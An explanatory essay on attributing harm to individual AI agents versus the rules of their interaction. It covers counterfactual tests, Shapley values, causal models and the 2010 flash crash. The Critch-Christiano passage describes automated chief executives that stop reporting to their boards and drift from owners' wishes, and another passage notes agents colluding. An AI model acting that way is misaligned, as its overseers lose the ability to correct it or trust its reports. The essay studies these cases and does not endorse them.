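# Attributing harm to individual AI agents or to the structure of their interactions

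## Agent, structure and harm: the distinction and how to test it

Automated agents set prices, trade shares and work together on office tasks, and sometimes a group of them does damage. An investigator then has to decide how much of the damage to attribute to one agent's conduct and how much to the arrangement under which the agents interacted. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers have all worked on this problem, mostly under different names. Someone who blames an agent will want to repair it, remove it or sue its owner, while someone who blames the arrangement will want new rules for everybody.

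Suppose two online shops sell the same book. Shop A's program sets its price 1% below Shop B's. Shop B has better reviews, so its program charges 25% more than Shop A. Either program would set sensible prices against a rival whose price was steady. Together, they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375 in every round of updates, so a book that starts at £10 costs about £84 at Shop B after ten rounds. Neither owner wanted this, although both programs did what their owners asked.

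### The terms

An *agent* is a program that chooses actions on behalf of a person or firm. Both shops' programs are agents, and so is a language model with tools. *Structure* is everything about the interaction that is not inside one agent: the rules, who sees what, the speed and order of moves, and how similar the agents are. In the bookshop case, it includes each program's ability to read the other's price and the lack of a price ceiling.

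An *emergent harm* is one that the agents produce together and that none of them would produce alone under the same rules. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour more strictly, as behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce or explain from the single components. That standard is awkward for an investigator because it depends on how good people are at deducing. Under it, the spiral would not count as emergent, since anyone who has read both shops' rules can do the multiplication and predict it.

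A *but-for cause* is something without which the harm would not have happened. The spiral has at least three: Shop A's rule, Shop B's rule and the visibility of prices. But if a Shop C runs a copy of Shop B's program, and Shop A undercuts whichever rival is cheaper, the spiral would continue if either B or C left the market. This is *overdetermination*, where a harm has more causes than it needed, so removing any one of them would not prevent it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that under a strict but-for standard, each participant in such a case can plead that someone else would have done it anyway, and if the plea works for one, it works for all. The usual solution is to count an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient action been present.

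Removing B is only one possible comparison. Any "what if" comparison needs a *reference agent*, the agent assumed in place of the real one, and this can be an absent agent, an average one or one that behaves reasonably. In the three-shop market, the result depends on this choice. With B absent, the price still grows by nearly 24% a round. If an average seller replaces B, say one that adds 10% to Shop A's price, growth slows to about 9% a round. If the replacement always charges £10, its cost plus a fixed margin, Shop A's price settles at £9.90.

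### Cause, fault and prevention

People often treat three questions as one: what caused the harm, who was at fault, and what change would prevent a repeat. Uber's fatal self-driving crash of early 2018, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), shows how much the answers can differ. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had disabled that braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Disabling it was therefore a but-for cause of the crash. Fault is harder to assign, because the engineers made that choice under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped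 with prevention, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the pressures had to change too, which is usually a job for regulation and liability law.

On the standard account that Thompson sets out, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Identifying the cause of a harm therefore doesn't settle who was at fault, though loose vocabulary tends to suggest that it does. Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no specific person or organisation was at fault. Calling a harm structural doesn't rule out fault, because somebody usually designed the structure, or could have changed it and didn't.

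Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the *problem of many hands*. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the results. In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) counted this problem among the barriers to accountability for computer systems. Thompson proposes that investigators separate structural defects from individual errors, then appoint named overseers to answer for the structure from then on.

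### The two tests

Separating defects from errors takes an experiment. In the *replacement test*, the investigator swaps one agent for a reference agent, keeps the rules, and checks whether the harm remains. In the *rule-change test*, the investigator keeps the agents, changes one feature of the structure, and checks again. The original event and these two tests fill three cells of a two-by-two table. The fourth cell, which combines both changes, is also worth filling.

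| | Rules as they were | One rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents as they were | The harm as it happened | Rule-change test |
| One agent replaced | Replacement test | Both changes at once |

If the replacement removes the harm and the rule change does not, the agent explains the harm, at least in comparison with that reference agent. If only the rule change removes it, the structure is the natural explanation, but overdetermination can produce the same result. Either Shop B or Shop C alone is enough to cause the harm, so an investigator has to replace both at the same time before ruling out either.

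The bookshop spiral fits neither description. Replacing Shop B's program with a fixed-price seller stops the spiral, and so does keeping both programs but barring sellers from reading each other's prices. The harm required both the agent and the rule, so the question of whether the agent or the structure caused it has no single answer. Assigning each a percentage doesn't settle the question, because the percentages depend on the choice of formula (Shapley values are the best-known one).

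If neither change alone prevents the harm but both together do, the agent and the rule were each sufficient for it. If the harm still occurs with both changes, the investigator has picked the wrong agent or the wrong rule.

Real harms vary in size, so the patterns are less clear-cut. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment that supplies all four cells. Four buyers and four sellers, all played by language models, could each trade one unit per period. The buyers' private values and the sellers' costs stayed fixed, and only the rules of exchange varied. The maximum joint gain was 120 per period. In a call market, everyone submits sealed bids or asks and a clearing rule matches them. In a continuous double auction, traders arrive in random order and accept a standing offer or post one. In a posted-offer market, sellers name take-it-or-leave-it prices. In bilateral bargaining,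 random pairs make one proposal each. Averaged over four model families, traders realised 88.6% of the possible gain in the call market and 56.4% in bilateral bargaining.

If the unrealised share of the gain is treated as the harm, Chupilkin's results by model and rule contain every pattern:

| Starting point | Gain lost | Model swapped | Rule changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, double auction | 64.8% | 10.9% (GPT-5) | 0.0% (call market) | 1.8% |
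| GPT-5, bargaining | 42.9% | 45.6% (GPT-5 mini) | 1.8% (call market) | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet, call market | 36.2% | 1.8% (GPT-5) | 45.2% (posted offers) | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet, bargaining | 66.8% | 42.9% (GPT-5) | 36.2% (call market) | 1.8% |

In the first row, either change removes most of the loss. The harm looks structural in the second row and attributable to the agent in the third. In the last row, each change alone fails to achieve more than a third of the available gain, and only both together achieve nearly all of it.

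These verdicts depend on which reference agent or market rule the investigator chose, so a report of the result should name that choice. Using Gemini as the reference agent in the second row, instead of GPT-5 mini, lowers the loss from 42.9% to 19.0%, so the structural reading holds only if the reference agent bargains as badly as GPT-5 does. In the third row, moving to the double auction instead of posted offers halves Claude Sonnet's loss. The experiment is also small (ten markets of five periods for each combination, with 2025 models), and it replaces every trader at once, which is less precise than replacing one suspect.

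A rule change can also appear to work when the real cause is extra computation, which new procedures for a group of agents often add. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, controls for this. One task spreads 16 clue cards among several workers, none of whom can find the answer from their own cards. With the same number of calls, a small model under a rule that brought every card into a shared table beat a much larger model without the rule by 58 percentage points. Under weaker versions of the rule, accuracy followed the share of decisive clues that reached the table: 26% with about a third, 96% with three quarters, and 100% with all of them. Across the study, Han also runs controls that keep a procedure but break the signal it is supposed to use, and credits the rule only if the gain then disappears. Most tests of rule changes would benefit from the same precaution.

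An investigator also cannot skip the replacement and infer how individuals behaved from the group's result. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in a repeated social dilemma played over a network. The agents could reproduce the overall course of cooperation in the human groups while following different individual rules from the people.

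### Structure first or agent first

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the terms usually used for the structural view. Analysts had been dividing the risks of AI into *misuse*, where a person uses a system unethically, and *accident*, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and to a single agent whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same, which is a prediction about the result of the replacement test. They use the analogy of an avalanche, where asking how the slope got so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Their historical example, which historians still dispute, is the European railway system of 1914. The trains worked as intended, but their interlocking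 timetables forced quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, strengthened the forecast by describing a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Who leads and who follows can change along the way. In another example, the "Production Web", companies automate, outcompete slower rivals, trade more and more among themselves, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. The companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. In a third, the banks adapt instead of dropping out. Competitive pressure leads to human extinction in all three. Critch still thinks agents matter. He compares describing agents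 and describing processes to chemistry and biology, and wants both better agents and less competitive pressure.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways interactions between agents can fail: miscoordination (agents share a goal but fail to cooperate), conflict (their goals differ) and collusion (they cooperate where cooperation is unwanted, as in a market). It also lists seven risk factors, including network effects and feedback loops. Two of its claims bear directly on attribution: that making each agent faithful to its own user does not prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge, and that a group of agents could develop dangerous goals or capabilities that no individual member has. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that beyond a certain point, correcting individual agents no longer restores the system.

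*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers only failures that are "multi-agent in nature" and treats single-agent failures as background. A checklist needs a boundary, and this one is reasonable, but a harm belongs to both categories if changing either the agent or the structure of interactions would remove it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives the clearest statement of the agent-first view in his replies under Critch's post. He calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its principal (the person or firm it acts for) wants. An aligned company, he argued, would automate, trade and produce as hard as any other, but he could not find the step in the story at which it turns its resources against its own shareholders. He argued that an aligned chief-executive program would explain to the board where things were heading, and if food and oxygen were running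 short, it would work to secure them. In his view, systems that know of a much better course for their principals and don't take it are badly misaligned, and the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems are misaligned in this way.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board tells its automated chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, and no board can get them to agree. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. He also doubted that competition punishes decent agents very much. By his estimate, an owner who saves 95% of income while the average is 99% still holds about half of the original share after the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in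 proportion to the saving rate, the owner keeps closer to 70%, which helps his case.)

Much of this dispute is about which reference agent to use. Critch replaces one company with another under the same pressure, and the process continues. Christiano replaces all the companies with agents that would warn their owners and look for a way out, and the process stops. Both can be right. Critch also expects lower competitive pressure to stop the process, so the Production Web may be another harm that changing either the agents or the pressure would remove. They still disagree about whether owners would keep such agents after a rival had abandoned them. The stories can't settle this, because their author decides what the replacement companies do.

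## Dividing a harm among several agents: Shapley values and causal models

The replacement test can show that a harm needed two agents, but it doesn't divide the harm between them. The best-known formula for dividing it is the *Shapley value*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 to divide gains among people who cooperate, and it works the same way for losses.

Suppose the customers of two pricing programs, A and B, overpay by £10 million in total. An investigator can rerun the market and finds that the overcharge would have been £4 million with A alone and zero with B alone. The simplest way to assign blame is to remove one program at a time and attribute the resulting drop in the overcharge to that program. Without A, the overcharge falls from £10 million to zero, so A gets £10 million. Without B, it falls to £4 million, so B gets £6 million. These figures add up to £16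 million, more than customers lost, because the part of the overcharge that needed both programs is counted in full against each.

### The formula and its axioms

Shapley's method adds the programs one at a time instead of removing them. If A comes first, it adds 4 to the harm, and B then adds 6. If B comes first, it adds 0, and A then adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives A a share of (4 + 10)/2 = 7 and B a share of (6 + 0)/2 = 3, which add up to the total harm of 10.

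For the general case, let N be the set of all n agents, and let v(S) be the harm when only the agents in group S act as they did, with reference agents in place of the rest. Agent i's share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what agent i adds to group S. The fraction is the proportion of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

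*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) applies this formula to blame and defends it with three axioms. *Efficiency* requires the individual shares to add up to the blame of the whole group. *Symmetry* requires that an agent's share not depend on its name, so two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same share. Under *strong monotonicity*, if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one case as it does in another, its share in the first case can't be smaller. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three. The axioms also imply that an agent that adds nothing to any group gets no blame.

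The axiom people mostly dispute is efficiency. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that collective responsibility isn't always divisible. A good stew, for example, gets its flavour from the way the ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a specific amount of it. The axioms can't be used to rebut Cooper's argument, because efficiency assumes that every unit of harm belongs to some individual.

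### Separate effects and interaction terms

Another way of writing the Shapley value shows what Cooper was worried about. For each group S, define the *interaction term* d(S) as the harm that S produces, minus everything that smaller groups inside S already account for:

$$d(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} d(T), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{d(S)}{|S|}$$

(This assumes v is zero when every agent is a reference agent. If some harm would remain then, the investigator subtracts it first.) Game theorists call these terms *Harsanyi dividends*, after the economist John Harsanyi. For a group of one, the term is that agent's separate effect. In the example, A's term is 4, B's is 0, and the pair's is 10 − 4 − 0 = 6. Each agent gets its separate effect plus an equal share of the term for each larger group it belongs to, so A gets 4 + 3 = 7 and B gets 0 + 3 = 3.

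The list of terms separates individual harm from joint harm, but the final Shapley values combine them. If, in a second market, A alone caused an overcharge of 7, B alone caused 3, and neither affected the other, the Shapley values would again be 7 and 3. Stopping the programs from reacting to each other would achieve nothing in this market, but could save customers up to 6 in the first. An investigator who reports only "7 and 3" therefore omits what a regulator most needs to know, which is how much of the harm is joint. For the first market, a better report would be "4 from A, and 6 from A and B together", which Cooper could accept. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) presents a tool for explaining groups of learning agents that similarly lists a "synergy index" for joint effects alongside the individual scores.

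Splitting each interaction term equally can also look unfair. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumping 100 pounds. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Neither load would have broken it alone, so the whole collapse is an interaction term and the Shapley value gives each person half. Many people would blame the first person more. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving the participants weights in such cases, but then somebody has to justify the weights.

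### Who is on the list

Suppose the two programs can push prices up together only because a market rule, R, lets them read each other's prices. The calculation above treated R as background, but an investigator could equally well list it as a third participant, in which case removing R is a rule-change test. A's separate effect is still 4, but the interaction term of 6 is now split equally among A, B and R. Although the market is the same, A's share falls from 7 to 6, B's falls from 3 to 2, and R gets 2.

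The same thing happens if the investigator splits a program into its modules. If B consists of two modules and the interaction needs both, counting them separately assigns 2 to each, so B's owner is assigned 4 instead of 3. Owners therefore have a reason to describe their own software as one program and the market's rules as several.

A defender of the method can reply that the investigator should fix the list before calculating anything, with one entry for each party that could have acted differently. That stops people from choosing the list to suit the answer, but it doesn't show that one list is correct. The interaction term, however, is 6 on all of these lists, and only the number of participants who share it changes.

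### Harms with more causes than they needed

Removing agents one at a time assigned too much blame in the first example, but it can assign too little when the harm is overdetermined. Suppose any two of three agents are enough to cause a harm of size 1, and all three act. If any one of them is removed, the other two still cause the harm, so each agent's share of the blame is zero.

The Shapley value gives each agent a third of the harm, because an agent makes the difference only when it joins second, and each agent joins second in a third of the orders. The interaction terms are 1 for each of the three pairs and 1 − 3 = −2 for the trio. A negative term means the agents partly duplicate one another's effect. Each agent gets half of each of its two pair terms and a third of the trio term, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3.

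The three-shop book market is a lopsided version of this, because the price spiral needs Shop A and at least one of Shops B and C. The interaction terms are 1 for A with B, 1 for A with C, and −1 for all three, so Shop A gets two thirds of the blame and the other two get a sixth each. This seems sensible, whereas one-at-a-time removal assigns all the blame to Shop A.

### Causal models

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to repair the but-for test more directly. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual causation* describes a situation with variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable from the values of others. An agent's act counts as a cause of a harm if three conditions hold, which Chockler and Halpern set out as follows:

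1. The act and the harm both happened.
2. There is some *contingency*, a setting of the other variables, under which the harm depends on the act. If the agent does act, the harm must still occur under this contingency, even when the variables that link the act to the harm go back to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise "throwing a rock and sneezing" could count as the cause of a broken bottle.)

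In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But if Billy hadn't thrown, the outcome would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. To avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause too, the model needs separate variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock never hit it, and when that variable is set to its actual value, his throw makes no difference.

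The Shapley value can't distinguish the two children because it uses only the harm that each group would cause. Either throw is enough, so each child is assigned half the harm. A causal model can distinguish them because it includes the process that led to the harm. The same problem would arise if a fast trading program did some damage just before a slower one would have done the same.

Causation in this sense is all or nothing, so Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make the harm depend on the agent. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before the result depends on any one vote, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification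 and Beyond* that the measure matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

When any two of three agents are enough to cause the harm, one of the other two has to drop out before the harm depends on a given agent. So k = 1, and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

| Method | Any two of three agents | Shop A with either B or C |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
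| Shapley value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

The degrees in the last row don't add up to 1, and Chockler and Halpern never meant them to. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The degree is useful for deciding which agent to watch but poorly suited to dividing damages among the agents.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightens the second condition. An investigator may now hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. If three agents act and any two would have been enough to cause the harm, each pair is a cause and each agent is only "part of a cause". This seems the more natural description of a joint harm. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is right, and thinks the most anyone can do is show that one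 is useful.

These models also exclude feedback, so a model in which A's price affects B's can't also have B's price affect A's. Pricing programs react to each other constantly, so an investigator has to include a separate variable for each program's price in each round.

### Blame over time

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that act over many rounds, where each decision changes the situation the others face next. The agents share a goal, and the loss to be explained is the gap between the best result they could have expected and the result their actual policies (rules for choosing actions) lead to. To calculate each agent's share of the blame, the researchers let each group of agents switch to its best policy while the others carry on as before, so the reference agent is an optimal one.

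In one of their experiments, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path. The team scores a point in each round if at least m agents take the lower path and loses a point otherwise. All four always take the upper path. When m is 1, any agent could have prevented the loss alone, so changing one agent at a time attributes the whole loss to each of them. When m is 2, no agent could have prevented it alone, so the same method attributes none of the loss to any of them. The Shapley values add up to the loss in both cases.

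But the Shapley value has a defect of its own, which is that an agent can improve the team's result and receive more blame for it. In a made-up case, a team of two programs could achieve a result of 10 at best, but the first program is faulty. If the second program ignores the fault, the team gets 4. If it compensates, the team gets 6, the most it can get while the first program stays faulty. Repairing the first program would raise the result to 10 if the second had ignored the fault, but only to 7 if the second had compensated, because it would still be compensating for a fault that was gone. The second program's Shapley blame is (6 − 4)/2 + (10 − 10)/2 = 1 if it ignores the fault and (6 − 6)/2 + (10 − 7)/2 = 1.5 if it compensates.

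Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can at once divide the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, assign nothing to agents that contribute nothing, and never raise an agent's blame when that agent improves the team's result. Their own method, *average participation*, leaves part of the loss unassigned and still guarantees only a weaker version of the last property. Cooper objected on philosophical grounds to efficiency, the requirement to divide the whole loss. The proof adds a practical reason to drop it, because designers who use blame scores to reward good behaviour may have to leave some of the harm undivided.

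Average performance is of limited use to someone investigating a single accident, so later work examined particular runs. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies actual causation to specific events in one sequence of decisions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) measures how much of an action's effect passes through the responses of chosen agents.

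*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with the Shapley value. In its main example, an AI system and a clinician treat a simulated patient with sepsis. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts it or substitutes another. In one case where the treatment fails, the researchers estimate that it would have succeeded with 82% probability if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation.

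To explain the 82%, they keep the clinician's actual choice at step 10 but let both agents act afterwards as they would have after the override. This raises the chance of success by about 37 percentage points, or 45.6% of the effect. The other 54.4% comes from the override's influence on the patient's condition. The Shapley value then divides the 45.6% between the two agents and assigns more of it to the AI.

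This division matters for blame because a clinician who is new to the AI system may know how a drug affects a patient but be unable to predict the AI's later recommendations. Triantafyllou and colleagues would therefore leave out the part of the effect that runs through the AI's responses and assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision. They also found that the effect through the clinician alone and the effect through the AI alone can't simply be added to get the effect through both. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the discrepancies were as large as 95%.

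The 54.4%, however, covers the patient's condition, not structural harm. Every rerun uses the same rule, under which the AI recommends and the clinician reviews. Finding out whether that rule was to blame would require changing it.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses *stochastic games*, in which several agents choose at the same time and chance affects what happens next. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib assume that any car outside the group under study does its best to prevent a crash. The probability of a crash is then 1 if neither car brakes, 0.6 if only the second does, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.12 if both do.

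The resulting shares are 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. The first car gets more because its brakes were more likely to work, so its failure to use them mattered more. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the cars would have crashed with probability 0.12 even if both had braked. Of the 0.88, 0.48 is the first car's separate effect, 0.08 is the second's, and the remaining 0.32 is their joint effect.

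### Choosing the reference agent

Mu and Najib's result depends heavily on what the other car does in the comparison. If the reference agent is an absent car instead of a braking one, the cars crash only when both are present, so the whole harm becomes an interaction term and each car gets 0.5.

The pricing example is just as sensitive. So far, removing B has meant leaving its place empty. Suppose instead that an average pricing program takes its place, and that A and this program together would overcharge customers by 8. Or suppose that B already behaves exactly as the reference program would, so that replacing it changes nothing. If the overcharge without A is still 0, the shares are:

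| In B's place | Overcharge with A | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| An average program | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| A program that behaves like B | 10 | 10 | 0 |

B's owner would prefer the last row. The but-for test also depends on the choice of reference agent, and a formula at least makes people state that choice. This is the usual defence of the formula, but it is a reason to report the shares under several reference agents, not to trust the shares under one. Some conclusions will hold whichever reference agent is used. In this example, A gets a larger share than B in every row.

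### Too many groups

With two agents, there are four groups to consider, counting the empty one. With n agents there are 2ⁿ, which is more than a million for 20 agents and more than a billion for 30.

The investigator can solve most of this problem by sampling orders at random and averaging what each agent adds. In the pricing example, A adds either 4 or 10 with equal probability, so after 100 random orders the estimate of its share would typically be within about 0.3 of the true value, 7. Weinberg's tool uses this kind of sampling. If many of the agents run identical software, there is even less to compute, because only the number of copies in a group matters, so 20 identical agents require 21 cases.

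However, sampling estimates only the merged shares, not the separate interaction terms. An investigator who wants the interaction terms can start with single agents and pairs. This takes 210 reruns for 20 agents and leaves out effects that need three or more agents.

Shortcuts can also bring back the errors of removing agents one at a time. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates Shapley shares for traffic accidents. To save time, it proposes first discarding every vehicle that could not have lowered the risk by changing its own action while the others repeated theirs. Because this filter changes only one agent's action at a time, it would discard all three agents if a harm happened in a single step and any two of them were enough to cause it. The filter should be safe only where the investigator has already ruled out overdetermination.

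### Rerunning events that happened once

Only one v(S) in the formula is the harm that actually occurred. The others describe situations that never happened, so the investigator needs a simulator or a way to replay the event to estimate them.

To divide responsibility among the vehicles in a crash, Niu and colleagues rebuilt three crashes from US government road-safety records in a driving simulator and divided each stretch of road into 8 to 12 cells. At each moment, some of the vehicles switched to the safest action available while the others repeated what they had done, and from then on all of them drove as safely as possible. In the first crash, the calculation assigned all the responsibility to a car that hit a pedestrian and none to the car beside it. In the second, it assigned half each to a car making a U-turn and the motorcycle it collided with. The calculation took 3 seconds for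 the first crash, which involved two vehicles, and 88 seconds for the second, which involved three.

The third crash involved an SUV that left a petrol station and merged into the path of a truck. The SUV received all the responsibility because the truck in the model could only keep going in its lane. If the truck could have braked, it might have received a share. Whoever builds the simulator decides which alternatives each agent had, and that choice can determine how responsibility is divided.

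Even with good records, several causal models can fit the same observations but imply different answers about what would have happened otherwise, as Triantafyllou and colleagues explain in the sepsis paper. *Agent-Specific Effects* deals with this by assuming *noise monotonicity*, which means roughly that a chance event that improves the outcome under one action never worsens it under another. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the same assumption in the sepsis paper, but concede that real systems often violate assumptions of this kind.

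They suggest calculating a range instead of a single figure where the assumption is doubtful. The 2021 paper offers a cautious way to use such a range when the investigator doesn't know the agents' exact policies. Its principle, *Blackstone consistency*, is that missing information should never increase anybody's blame. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Suppose the investigator knows only that A alone would have caused an overcharge of between 3 and 5. A's share is then between 6.5 and 7.5, and B's is between 2.5 and 3.5. Giving each program its lowest figure assigns 9 of the 10 and leaves 1 unassigned.

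A but-for test also requires claims about events that never happened, usually made without a written model. These claims are easier to test for programs than for people, because an investigator who has the code and the logs can run the programs again. It is harder to reproduce how human customers and competitors would have reacted. But the Shapley value requires more imagined cases than a single but-for test, so there are more opportunities for error.

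### Causal share and fault

A large causal share doesn't by itself show fault. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, and Niu and colleagues leave out traffic law and driving conventions.

Chockler and Halpern close part of the gap by separating responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what an agent knew before it acted. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten contains live bullets, and none of the marksmen know which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because that is the responsibility he could expect to bear when he fired. An investigator can instead base blame on what an agent should have known, which would give a high degree of blame to a doctor who never checked for a well-documented side effect.

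Friedenberg and Halpern also consider how hard it would have been to act differently. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too. Individually, they are almost blameless, since none of them could have expected to save the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first. It is very blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines or installed sensors, but bears little blame if they had no common language and no way to coordinate. The total blame thus depends partly on the structure of their interactions, and the Shapley value then divides it among the members.

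Legal scholars have also applied Shapley values to damages, and a defender of the method can bring it closer to legal fault by choosing a suitable reference agent. An agent that behaves just like its reference agent adds nothing to any group, so its share is zero. If the reference agent takes reasonable care, the shares measure only the effects of departing from reasonable care. The court still has to decide what reasonable care would have been, which the formula doesn't determine. With this reference agent, no agent's share includes the harm that would remain if all of them had behaved reasonably. At the snowy junction, if reasonable care means braking, this is the 0.12 chance that both cars brake and still slide into each other. Reducing it would take better tyres, a gritted road or a rule that only one car may enter at a time.

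## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% in four and a half minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. No news explained either movement. Regulators, prosecutors and economists have since blamed a mutual fund's selling program, a small group of very fast traders, broken links between exchanges, and a man trading from his parents' home. They had a record of every trade in the market at the centre of the crash, but they could not rerun the afternoon without one of these suspected causes to see whether prices would still have crashed.

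### Minute by minute

The crash centred on the *E-mini*, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 and traded only on the electronic platform of CME, a Chicago exchange. A trader there can either place an order in the *order book* to wait at a chosen price, or trade at once against an order already waiting.

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission released the final version of the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its main passages. Traders had been nervous all day about the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which later studies identify as Waddell & Reed, started a program to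 sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. This was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Under this rule, the program sells more when volume is high, but high volume doesn't always mean that buyers are plentiful. Suppose an investor sells 100 contracts to a fast trader, who sells them to another, and so on until they have changed hands five times. The volume is 500, so the program sells another 45 in the next minute. If the first fast trader had kept the contracts, the volume would have been 100 and the program would have sold 9. In both cases buyers have taken on only 100 contracts, and in the first case the last buyer may hold them for only a few seconds.

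For the first few minutes there were enough buyers. Fast traders, slower intermediaries and long-term investors bought some of the contracts. *Arbitrageurs*, who profit from price differences between markets, bought others while selling the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades kept prices in line across markets but also spread the selling to the share market.

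The decline steepened at about 2:42, and the contract lost nearly 5% in the next three and a half minutes, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), another paper called *The Flash Crash*. Fast traders were passing contracts back and forth, which the CFTC staff report called a "hot potato" effect. Shortly before 2:45:28, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. By then the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,600 a minute. Spreading the whole order evenly over the rest of the trading session would have meant selling about 730 a minute. The order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

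At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Some of the most extreme prices in individual shares came after the pause. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many came from small investors, some of whom had left standing instructions to sell if the price fell to a certain point. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

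### The pause as a rule-change test

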